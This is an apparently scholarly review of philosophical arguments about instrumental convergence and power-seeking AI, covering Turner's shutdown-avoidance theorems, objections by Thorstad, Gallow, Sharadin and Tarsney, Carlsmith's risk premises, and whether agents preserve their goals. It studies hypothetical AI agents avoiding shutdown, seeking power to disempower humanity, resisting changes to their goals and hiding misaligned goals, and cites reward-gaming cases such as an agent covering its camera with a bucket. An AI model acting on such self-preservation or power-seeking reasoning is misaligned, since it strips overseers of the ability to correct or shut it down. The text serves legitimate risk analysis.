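Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems. He questions whether the mathematics, which he doesn't dispute, supports the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

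He calls one objection "premise shifting". The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe needs a reason to think that a machine would want to take control from people. The tendency of agents to seek POWER does not provide that reason, because POWER only means being well placed to achieve one's goals. An agent could seek it to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

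This seems right, partly because Turner and his coauthors themselves call resource acquisition a conjecture. But Thorstad slightly understates what the theorems show. He takes them to support the claim that an agent whose goals would already disempower humanity will resist shutdown. They also apply to agents without such goals, and if people control the off-switch, a machine with harmless goals might come into conflict with them over it. Thorstad allows that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown. No theorem shows that they would, and many machines might need only a backup copy or a locked door to avoid being shut down.

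His second objection is that the danger may be easy to fix. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so by Turner's theorem most reward functions favour going there. For example, suppose Dreamland has 98 states and the only alternative is the right room with its two corners. If all the rewards are independent and random, the best state to stay in for ever is in Dreamland 98% of the time.

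Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that agents will go to Dreamland, but then we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent will see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, but then they can no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown simply because it is one state among many.

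Dreamland is a good objection to counting states, because the answer depends on how finely we divide up the world. It shouldn't be expected to work as a safety measure, since the number of dream states doesn't matter to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Turner has explored a possible reply to the objection, which is to count only the features that rewards depend on. If all the dream states have the same relevant features, they count as one option. The results then depend on the features and on which rewards are plausible. In one of his examples, a system learns to play the strategy game *StarCraft II* and gets a reward based on the resources it has at the end. If every resource has a negative weight, the system learns to throw its resources away, and rearranging the weights makes no difference because they are all negative.

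Thorstad's strongest objection concerns the step from counting to predicting. He gives the eight states in the example with two rooms these values:

- shutdown: 3
- the two corners of the left room: 2 each
- the two corners of the right room: 1 each
- the starting point and the two entrances: 0 each

This agent prefers to be shut down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it prefers the right room, and if we swap the 3 with one of the 2s, it prefers the left. We can work out how unusual the original agent is. There are 1,680 different ways to arrange these eight numbers, and for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, or about 19%. (Thorstad describes the rearrangements as "involutions", which only swap pairs, while Turner's definition counts every rearrangement. His objection applies either way.)

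But an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad thinks the best interpretation of the argument is that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it a different arrangement. He doubts this. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping is best in only a quarter of the arrangements, but listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal.

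Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but counting rearrangements doesn't establish it. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect moral learning or training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is also a prediction about training, and comparing a machine with a decent person does little to support it. His objection succeeds against the inference from the theorems, but it doesn't show that trained machines will be safe.

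### Turner's own criticism

Turner's doubts about the theorems mostly concern how AI systems learn. In May 2023 he added a warning to one of his posts about them. He still thought the post was beautiful and its narrow technical claims were correct, but he now considered it practically irrelevant to making AI systems pursue what people intend.

One of his reasons is that a reward function isn't a goal. In reinforcement learning, rewards determine how the training algorithm adjusts a neural network, but the network need not represent them or try to obtain them. Turner and Tadepalli had already said in a footnote that training with a reward doesn't ensure that a system will keep pursuing that reward in new situations. The system that learned to collect shields when its trainers rewarded it for apples is an example. If goals can differ from rewards in this way, a count of reward functions isn't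 a count of the goals that trained systems will have.

His other reason is that trained policies aren't optimal. In anything like the real world, an optimal policy would have to include the perfect response to every situation, which no computer could work out. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues had described a related oddity in their definition of power. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, so anyone who can choose a ticket counts as having the power to win. They proposed a version of POWER based on the policies an agent knows how to find, but their main theorems use the original.

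Another researcher had told Turner years earlier that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. Turner answered that he should understand the simplest case first. He later wrote that he had been wrong, and that not listening had made his work far less useful. This is perhaps too harsh. Simplified models often help, and the theorems did show that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without any survival instinct, which people were still arguing about in 2019. The mistake was to expect the theorems to predict what trained systems would do.

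Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan by comparing outcomes according to an internal utility function, and he thinks the sequel has a better chance of applying to realistic training. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that training might eventually produce agents that plan this way, but they labelled this as speculation.

In a more recent post, Turner argues that there can be no instrumental convergence without assumptions about "AI psychology", by which he means anything that affects how a system chooses its actions. He is responding to people who say that the danger lies in the space of possible plans itself. They claim that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, would very probably kill everyone if carried out.

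Turner thinks this confuses two ideas. Instrumental convergence means that most *goals* give an agent reason to act in similar ways. The argument about random plans relies on what he calls "success-conditioned convergence", the idea that most *plans* that would achieve a difficult goal are dangerous. Both depend on how the agent chooses. Reality determines which plans are possible and how much success an agent must give up to be safe, but not whether the agent will give it up. If a promising plan involves lying, one system may reject it and keep looking, while another carries it out.

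Turner accepts that the psychology of the system hardly matters if no safe plan would succeed. One reader also objected that counting can be a good first explanation even when exceptions are possible. If you close an open door between two containers of gas, you will almost certainly not trap 55% of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that uneven. Somebody with a fast enough device could trap that many by letting particles through selectively, but that doesn't make the ordinary explanation wrong.

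An example with invented numbers shows how far each side is right. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 successful plans are dangerous, so a system that picks one at random will choose a dangerous plan 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that the system checks each plan before acting, never rejects a safe one, and catches 99.9% of the dangerous ones. For every 1,000 plans it considers, about one safe plan and one dangerous plan will pass. The check helps a great deal, as Turner would expect, but dangerous plans are so common that even with a check this good, the system will act on one about half the time.

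## Whether useful goals are goals that agents will pursue

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that some goals would help many agents, "implying that" these agents are likely to pursue those goals. Several philosophers have doubted that the second claim follows from the first.

Gallow argues that a goal can be useful to an agent that is unlikely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow with all sorts of projects, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time and the attempt would probably fail. What an agent pursues depends on the time and resources it would take, the chance of success, the consequences of failure and what else the agent could be doing. People who argue that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gather resources may mean that having resources would help it, or that going after them would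 be rational. Gallow objects that people establish the first claim, which is easier to support, and then rely on the second. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Gallow in separating the two claims.

Gallow objects to the natural answer that a superintelligence could get resources at low cost. Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the machine's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. This objection is only half right, because a machine's desires determine whether it minds spending an hour but not how many hours a plan takes, and a more capable machine can usually get the same resources in less time.

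### An agent with random desires

Goals that resources don't help are easy to find. If a machine's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling energy delays the milk. But a few exceptions don't refute a claim about what is likely, so Gallow tests the claim with probabilities.

The test concerns an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Gallow assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy her, under three conditions. The expected value is the same for every world, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and learning how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much she likes the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow counts an act as convergent if her chance of choosing it is better than 1/*n*, where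 *n* is the number of acts available. This bar is deliberately low. If Sia had three acts available, one with a 38% chance would count as convergent even though she would probably choose another.

Gallow includes what Sia herself does in the description of each world, because a machine that loves calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn people into computers. Sia can therefore like or dislike an act as well as its results.

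Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. So no act has more than a 50% chance of being her choice, because she would have to prefer it to every alternative, and she has only a 50% chance of preferring it to any given one. Gallow also proves that when there are n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being her choice, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

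Within those limits, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and an average of several random numbers tends to lie closer to the middle than a single random number. A gamble is therefore less likely than a sure thing to be the best or worst option. Gallow proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution, and measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding up the squares and taking the square root of the total. A sure thing scores 1 and an even gamble between two worlds scores about 0.71.

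Suppose Sia has three acts to choose from. Two of them each lead to one particular world for certain, and the third is an even gamble between two other worlds. She will choose each certain act about 34.8% of the time and the gamble about 30.4% of the time. If the third act instead spread its probability evenly over a hundred worlds, she would choose it about 25.2% of the time, which is close to the minimum. So she is biased against leaving things to chance, but not very strongly, and the bias doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks a machine that makes itself more intelligent leaves more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

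Sia also leans towards choices that leave her more choices later, and this bias can be much larger. In a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", a different prize is on offer each day and the game ends as soon as Sia takes one. With five prizes, the first is her favourite only a fifth of the time, so there is an 80% chance that she waits on the first day. With a hundred prizes, the chance is 99%. The limit of 50% doesn't apply here because many different plans begin with waiting.

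Gallow shows that this isn't a bias towards staying alive, although it looks like a point in Bostrom's favour and resembles Turner's theorem about keeping options open. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with a round of Russian roulette, so if Sia picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger.

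Sia's last bias is towards keeping her present desires, which Bostrom lists as goal-content integrity. Gallow finds no general bias towards the other four values on Bostrom's list (self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technology and resources). The biases are also of little help in predicting whether Sia would harm people. She might remove people because they could limit her options, or keep them because other agents give her more decisions to make. An act can also remain improbable despite a bias towards it. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either.

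The model's weakest assumption is that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. We should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that loves a world with a million paperclips will surely also like a world with a million and one. Allowing for this would shrink some of the biases Gallow finds. If Sia values both possible results of the even gamble equally, the gamble is equivalent to a sure thing, and she again has a one-in-three chance of choosing each of the three acts. If the last four prizes in "Take or Wait?" are nearly identical mugs, she is in effect choosing between two prizes, and her chance of waiting drops from 80% to about 50%.

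But allowing for similarity could also support Bostrom's thesis. If most agents want *more* of something, whatever it is, then resources would help most of them, but Gallow's way of drawing desires rules out any such pattern in advance. The absence of a bias towards resources is therefore partly a result of the method. Gallow acknowledges that real machines will get their goals from training, not from a random draw, and ends the paper by calling for empirical work on what they will want.

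### Thorstad's ladder

Thorstad divides Bostrom's sentence in the same place as Gallow and then adds a third claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would make many agents more likely to achieve their goals, in many situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

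Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it. Money helps Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad doubts this is only because they expect to fail, since most people find the prospect unappealing.

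Thorstad notes that several recent authors define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. His examples are Bales and colleagues; Dung, in a 2024 paper arguing that AI may soon disempower humanity; and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, in a forthcoming chapter. The table lists them with Bostrom and Russell.

| Who states it | What the statement says | Where it falls on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
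| Bostrom (2012) | Certain values help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them | Goal Realization, with an inference to Goal Pursuit |
| Bales and colleagues | Gaining resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for many final goals | Goal Realization |
| Dung (2024) | Certain goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations | Goal Realization |
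| Ngo and Bales | Survival, resources and technology are useful for "almost any final goal" | Goal Realization, for more goals than Bostrom's formal wording covers |
| Russell, in *Spectrum* | Self-preservation, resources and even taking over the world are subgoals of any objective | Goal Pursuit, and in the extreme case Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

Ngo and Bales attribute their version to Bostrom, though it is wider than his formal thesis in one respect and omits half of it. Defining the thesis as Goal Realization is reasonable and makes it much easier to defend, but an author who does this has to argue separately that machines will pursue goals that are useful to them.

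### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith set out the best-known argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It makes six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, and afford, AI systems that are powerful in the relevant ways and act as agents.
2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
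3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, with serious effects.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% for all of them being true, which he later raised to more than 10%. So he never claimed that catastrophe was the default outcome. Instrumental convergence supports the fourth premise, because power is useful for many goals, and also the third, because it is hard to think of a useful goal that power wouldn't help achieve.

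Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". This is true if "power" just means the ability to get what one wants, but Gallow finds it uninteresting for that reason. Birthday candles can't do any harm either if having them has no downside, yet nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them. Carlsmith inferred only that a badly aligned agent would generally have an incentive to gain power "other things equal", which is closer to Goal Realization than to Goal Pursuit.

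### Whether misalignment is enough

According to Thorstad, defenders usually argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by claiming that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would probably go far enough to disempower humanity. He thinks misalignment alone doesn't support the second claim. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires agents that are much more drastically misaligned. They might see far too little wrong with disempowering humanity, or they might value something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh the harm. Thorstad calls the latter "rapid swamping".

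Defenders point to experiments in which training went wrong. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for having few *visibly* dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, the reward for stacking a red Lego brick on a blue one depended on how high the top of the red brick was, so the system stood the red brick on its end and let it fall. Those rewards were badly chosen, but a reasonable one can also produce the wrong goal. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was in a place with plenty of keys. Defenders add that people may not notice a bad goal in a complicated system, especially if the system has a reason to hide it.

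Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen and may go undetected, but denies that they will become as large as the argument requires. Programmers had to give these simple systems their goals in crude numerical form, whereas a language model already understands a great deal about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in Russell's story, it refused and explained why. He also expects training on a wider range of situations to make a system less likely to learn the wrong goal.

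The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a machine can explain what is wrong with a plan without caring that it is wrong. Thorstad's stronger point is that none of the known failures comes close to anything as drastic as disempowering people. But agents in small simulated worlds never had the chance to disempower anyone, so their failures can't show that the problem would stay small.

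The best reply to Thorstad is that the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as he states it, because the danger can be serious even if most agents are harmless. His version requires that a wide range of agents be likely to go that far, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise is only about *some* misaligned systems. If companies deployed a thousand powerful agents, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to take over, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would be false, but there would be a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one agent tried. This figure is only illustrative, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to go wrong together or not at all. A lone agent would also have to get past the other 999 to succeed.

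An agent with moral scruples could also disempower humanity if its other goals outweighed them. Suppose a machine counts disempowering humanity as a loss of a million units and each factory it runs as a gain of one. It leaves people alone while it could gain at most a thousand factories, but not once it could gain ten million, even though its values haven't changed. If its interest in factories tails off after the first few thousand, this never happens. So a lot depends on whether training produces agents that never lose interest in gaining more, and neither Thorstad's examples nor his opponents' show whether it does.

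Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, has since moved somewhat closer to Gallow's point about downsides. He treats instrumental convergence as a question about the trade-offs a machine faces in deciding whether to seek power. He suggests that the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that machines could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is hard, the trade-offs become more complicated and the argument is somewhat weaker.

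### What it means to promote a goal

Gallow and Thorstad mostly do not dispute Goal Realization. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks whether it holds for *extreme* resources. Philosophers widely agree that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, but they disagree about what "promotes" means.

Sharadin concludes that promoting a goal always involves a comparison between one action and another. The usual account says that an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, which requires a baseline. Doing nothing can't be the baseline, because sometimes doing nothing is the way to succeed. If a job applicant will get the post unless he pesters somebody about it, sitting still promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than sitting still does. Sharadin examines two other baselines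 and finds similar trouble with both. On the comparative view, sitting still *rather than* sending an email promotes getting the job.

How worried we should be depends on which options are being compared. Sharadin imagines somebody called Brett who has reason, almost whatever his goals are, to cook and eat people rather than poison. This should alarm us only if Brett often has to choose between the two. In the same way, seeking extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but few machines will face that choice, and we could prevent it by giving each machine a basic income. It would be much more worrying if seeking extreme resources rather than moderate ones promoted almost any goal, but this is false. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and a person who wants to be middle class needs to avoid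 having too much money.

These examples count more against "almost any goal" than against Bostrom's formal wording, which says only "a wide range". An agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips in Bostrom's example, can still have reason to get more resources to check its work, but only if the extra checking has no relevant downside. The basic income looks less convincing because, while it might keep the gum buyer out of trouble, a machine whose goal was to compute as many digits of pi as possible would spend it on computers and seek more.

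Sharadin discusses open-ended goals of that kind, and replies that having extreme resources isn't the same as pursuing them. Suppose a machine wants to reach some enormous number of digits. With moderate resources, which it can simply take, it has a 50% chance. With extreme resources it would have a 90% chance, but if it tries to get them and fails, it loses everything. If the attempt succeeds half the time, trying gives the machine only a 45% chance, so it should settle for moderate resources. The machine faces the same choice as Gallow's billionaire, but here we can see when the answer changes, which is when the attempt succeeds more than about 56% of the time.

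On a rival account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world a better match for what the goal describes. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but buying a warehouse full of equipment does not, because it counts no sand. This account avoids the dangerous conclusion, but it also seems to imply that ordinary planning does not promote goals. A woman who saves up for a flight to see her brother, for example, is no closer to having seen him until she flies. Sharadin notes that supporters usually combine this account with one about probability, which brings back the comparison between actions.

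### Whether power-seeking would harm people

A machine might seek power of a kind that people wouldn't recognise. In *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), Maomei Wang argues that predictions about power-seeking depend on the unstated assumption that a machine will understand how the world works much as we do. If it doesn't, it may not want any familiar kind of power. Wang thinks this weakens the argument from instrumental convergence to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. But such a machine could still be dangerous, because it might discover kinds of power that nobody had thought to guard. Wang therefore wants researchers to align both a machine's values and its model of the world with ours.

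The worry seems small for machines that learn from human writing and work among people, because such a machine needs to know what money does to predict anything about an economy. The worry is more serious for machines far more capable than us. Even then, the risk to people depends on whether getting the power would take away something they need, not on whether the power is familiar.

### Tarsney's partial defence

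In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney thinks the idea that power is a convergent goal contains an important truth, and tries to state it more generally than Turner did, without assuming that an agent collects rewards step by step. The paper defends only this part of the argument for catastrophe.

In the model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At any point, each strategy available to the agent gives it a *lottery*, an assignment of probabilities to the outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. As in Gallow's model, we know nothing about what the agent wants, so Tarsney gives it random utilities. No outcome gets special treatment, no pattern of preferences is impossible, and the agent is almost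 certain to care about something.

Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses it with probability 1. Each must hold for every way of drawing the random utilities that meets those conditions. Which of them holds depends on what "more power" means.

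| What "more power" means | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps every lottery it would have had in the other position and gains some more. | Strict |
| The agent can improve on every lottery in the other position, in any direction it likes. | Absolute |
| After we swap the labels of some outcomes, the agent has every lottery from the other position and some more. | Weak |
| After we swap the labels of some outcomes, the agent can improve on every lottery in any direction. | Strict |

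The first row gives only strict convergence because the agent may have no use for what it gains. The second row describes something, like money or energy, that would help an agent whatever it wanted, so any agent with preferences would choose it. The last two rows compare how wide a range of lotteries the agent has, regardless of their outcomes.

Tarsney uses these results to support some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, over what happens without it. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival adds to its options. Free information does too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. The argument for acquiring resources needs more idealised assumptions, and Tarsney admits that real choices nearly always rule something out, so one option will rarely include everything the other offers.

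Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival largely because they describe outcomes differently. Sia's worlds include a record of what she did, so she can't reach the same world by two different acts. If outcomes in Tarsney's model included such a record, the first two rows of the table would never apply. His results fit an agent that cares where it ends up but not how it gets there. Tarsney considers agents with an aversion to seeking power and suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, an attraction to power is just as likely. That is fair, but developers have good reason to instil the aversion and hardly any to instil the attraction.

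#### Why power can't rank every option

Many pairs of positions don't fit any row of the table. Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair and also predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. The proof uses two kinds of position, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the *veto* position, the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the *boost* position, it raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

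An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0. A veto guarantees it a good outcome, while a boost leaves a one-in-six chance of the bad one and so is worth only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so the veto is worth 1/3 to it and the boost 1/2. Random agents will therefore tend to choose the veto if most of them are easy to please, and the boost if most are hard to please. We can't say which position is more powerful until we know something about what the agents want, as was also true of Turner's POWER.

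#### When near-absolute power is within reach

The gap in the ranking matters less at the top, because an agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty. The easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent would then both get an outcome worth 1, and no position could be better for either of them. Real agents will never have that much power, but Tarsney points out that nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much.

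Whether an agent seeks near-absolute power still depends on its chance of success and on what it would give up by trying. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that expects 0.2 without trying will try whenever its chance of success is above 20%, while an agent that already expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects most agents to find near-absolute power tempting unless their other prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up a lot. The thesis may predict very little in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power and trying for it rules out a quiet life.

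One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings and would go along with anything any of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They couldn't all have that power if they wanted different things and wouldn't give way. The argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent that seeks power would also have reason to disempower others, and Tarsney leaves open when that would be the case. If a machine wanted something that people were determined to refuse, it couldn't have absolute power while they could still refuse it.

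## Whether a rational agent preserves its final goals

Gallow's agent with random desires leaned towards only one of the five goals on Bostrom's list: keeping the desires it already had. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and thinks an agent has reason to keep its present final goals because it is then more likely to achieve them. Three philosophers have since argued that a rational agent may abandon its goals anyway.

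### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom never said that agents would always keep their final goals. He lists four factors that could lead an agent to change them on purpose:

- Social signalling: an agent that needs others to trust it could adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let them verify that it has done so.
- Social preferences: others may care what an agent's goals are, and the agent may change them to satisfy those others or to frustrate them.
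- Preferences about its own goals: an agent may want, as a final goal, to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion.
- Storage costs: part of a utility function may take up more resources than it is worth. Suppose a rule would gain a machine a thousand paperclips in a situation that has a one-in-a-million chance of arising. The rule is worth a thousandth of a paperclip, so the machine should delete it if storing it uses up even one.

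Footnotes add two more cases. An agent whose concepts change may have to translate its goal into the new ones, as Tegmark's soul-saving machine would. An agent may also treat its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might then adopt a final goal of helping them, because that would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it. Bostrom points out that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

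People also change their goals knowingly. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which involves the same change in goals.

In all these cases, the agent uses its current goals to decide whether to change them. So does the machine in the paper by Miller and colleagues, which rewrites its utility function to win trust. These exceptions limit how often an agent will keep its goals, but they rely on the same reasoning as the general rule that agents preserve their goals.

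### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the reasoning for goal preservation in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A man who wants to catch the early train but knowingly stays in bed fails at means-rationality. If he asks whether the trip is worth making, he is exercising ends-rationality. Bostrom's theses concern only means-rationality, since orthogonality allows a brilliant agent to have an end that nobody has any reason to want. Adding ends-rationality wouldn't support goal preservation either, because an agent that examined its ends might find a reason to drop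 them.

Suppose that on Monday a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips. It makes as many as it can that day, and in the evening it switches its goal to baking cakes. On Tuesday it bakes cakes and makes no paperclips, but by then making them is no longer its goal. The machine never seems to have a goal while failing to take the means to it.

A person in the machine's position might have other reasons not to change goals. Someone who thinks murder is wrong may have a moral reason not to turn into a murderer, and someone whose well-being depends on a goal may be worse off without it. But the convergence thesis is meant to cover machines that have neither morality nor well-being, so its defenders can't rely on these reasons.

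The argument gets some support from a common view of what instrumental rationality requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* imagines somebody who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality only rules out having that intention and belief without intending the killing, so the person can comply by giving up the aim of staying in power. If people may give up an end to avoid an unwelcome means, a machine can presumably give up the goal of making paperclips for the same reason.

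### When the agent goes wrong

Most critics reply that the machine goes wrong on Monday evening, when it decides to switch. One critic made this point in the LessWrong comments under *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, using a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting something she needs to do to get it.

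Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the missing means is having the goal itself, because the agent then no longer has the goal when it fails to achieve it. The critic answers that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when it fails to achieve it.

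The critic seems to be right. A father might want his daughter to inherit his house but never get round to signing a will. That would be irrational, even though the house would go to somebody else only after his death, when he no longer had any goals to fail at. Southan and colleagues' reason for their exception applies to him, though they could say that the exception itself doesn't, since the means he lacked was a signature. The same reason applies to an agent that lets itself be destroyed, so if that reason were good, it would also undermine Bostrom's case for self-preservation.

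The wide-scope view doesn't rescue Marian. The philosopher John Broome has a version of the requirement, set out in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, in which the end, the beliefs and the intended means all belong to the same moment. It applies to Marian on the first day as follows:

1. She intends the wall to be blue.
2. She believes that it won't be unless she presses the button.
3. She believes that she won't press the button unless she now intends to.
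4. So rationality requires her to intend, now, to press it.

She could also comply by giving up the blue wall immediately. She would not comply if she kept intending it all day while knowingly letting the intention lapse overnight. The wide-scope view therefore permits an agent to drop its goal at once, which is less than Southan and colleagues need for the delayed case.

### What the agent is trying to maximise

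Other commenters thought the argument worked only for an extremely short-sighted machine. Whether the paperclip-maker should switch goals depends on how it scores its options. In an invented example, the machine makes 10 paperclips on Monday whatever it decides. On Tuesday it makes 10 more if it keeps its goal, or bakes 50 cakes if it switches.

| What the machine adds up | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes | Better option |
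|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made on Monday | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 | Keep |
| Whatever it wants on each day, at one point per item | 20 | 60 | Switch |

Bostrom had in mind the machine in the middle row. It judges Tuesday by the goal it has on Monday, so switching goals loses it 10 paperclips. One commenter cited a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which concludes that an agent will resist a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal. The machine in the bottom row, which Everitt and colleagues call a hedonistic agent, is no more reassuring, because it would, if it could, give itself a goal so easy that it could hardly fail.

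Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on any of these scoring rules, because it isn't about particular utility functions and doesn't include the claim that agents would gain by switching. But this doesn't resolve the case in the middle row. On Monday evening, a machine that maximises expected paperclips over its whole existence has a better option and a worse one, and picking the worse one is a mistake by the machine's own standard.

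*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the standard conclusion that a machine fixated on maximising a utility function, and clever enough to foresee the effects of its actions, will never choose to alter that function. "Never" is too strong even for the middle row. Bostrom's exceptions allow such a machine to change its goal when doing so gets it more of what it wants now. It can also change its goal when the change would not affect its behaviour. In another LessWrong comment, a machine wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing people could not get it any more paperclips, it could delete the part about not killing and behave exactly as before.

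Another objection, from the commenter Seth Herd, is that Southan and colleagues had separated goals from desires. An employee who claims to have the goal of finishing a report but doesn't care whether it gets finished doesn't have much of a goal. If having a goal includes mechanisms that steer decisions towards achieving it, those mechanisms will also steer the agent away from deciding to abandon it. Southan uses a less demanding definition, in which a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about, and accepted that this part of the argument needed more work. Southan added that "timing" was left over from an earlier draft and was no longer the best name for the problem.

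People often behave as the thin definition describes. They take up a project, pursue it competently and then lose interest, without having cared beforehand whether their interest would last. A machine could treat its tasks the same way, working on each one while it lasts and doing nothing to prolong it. It would be means-rational in an ordinary sense, but it would not be maximising anything over its whole existence.

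### A requirement or a prediction

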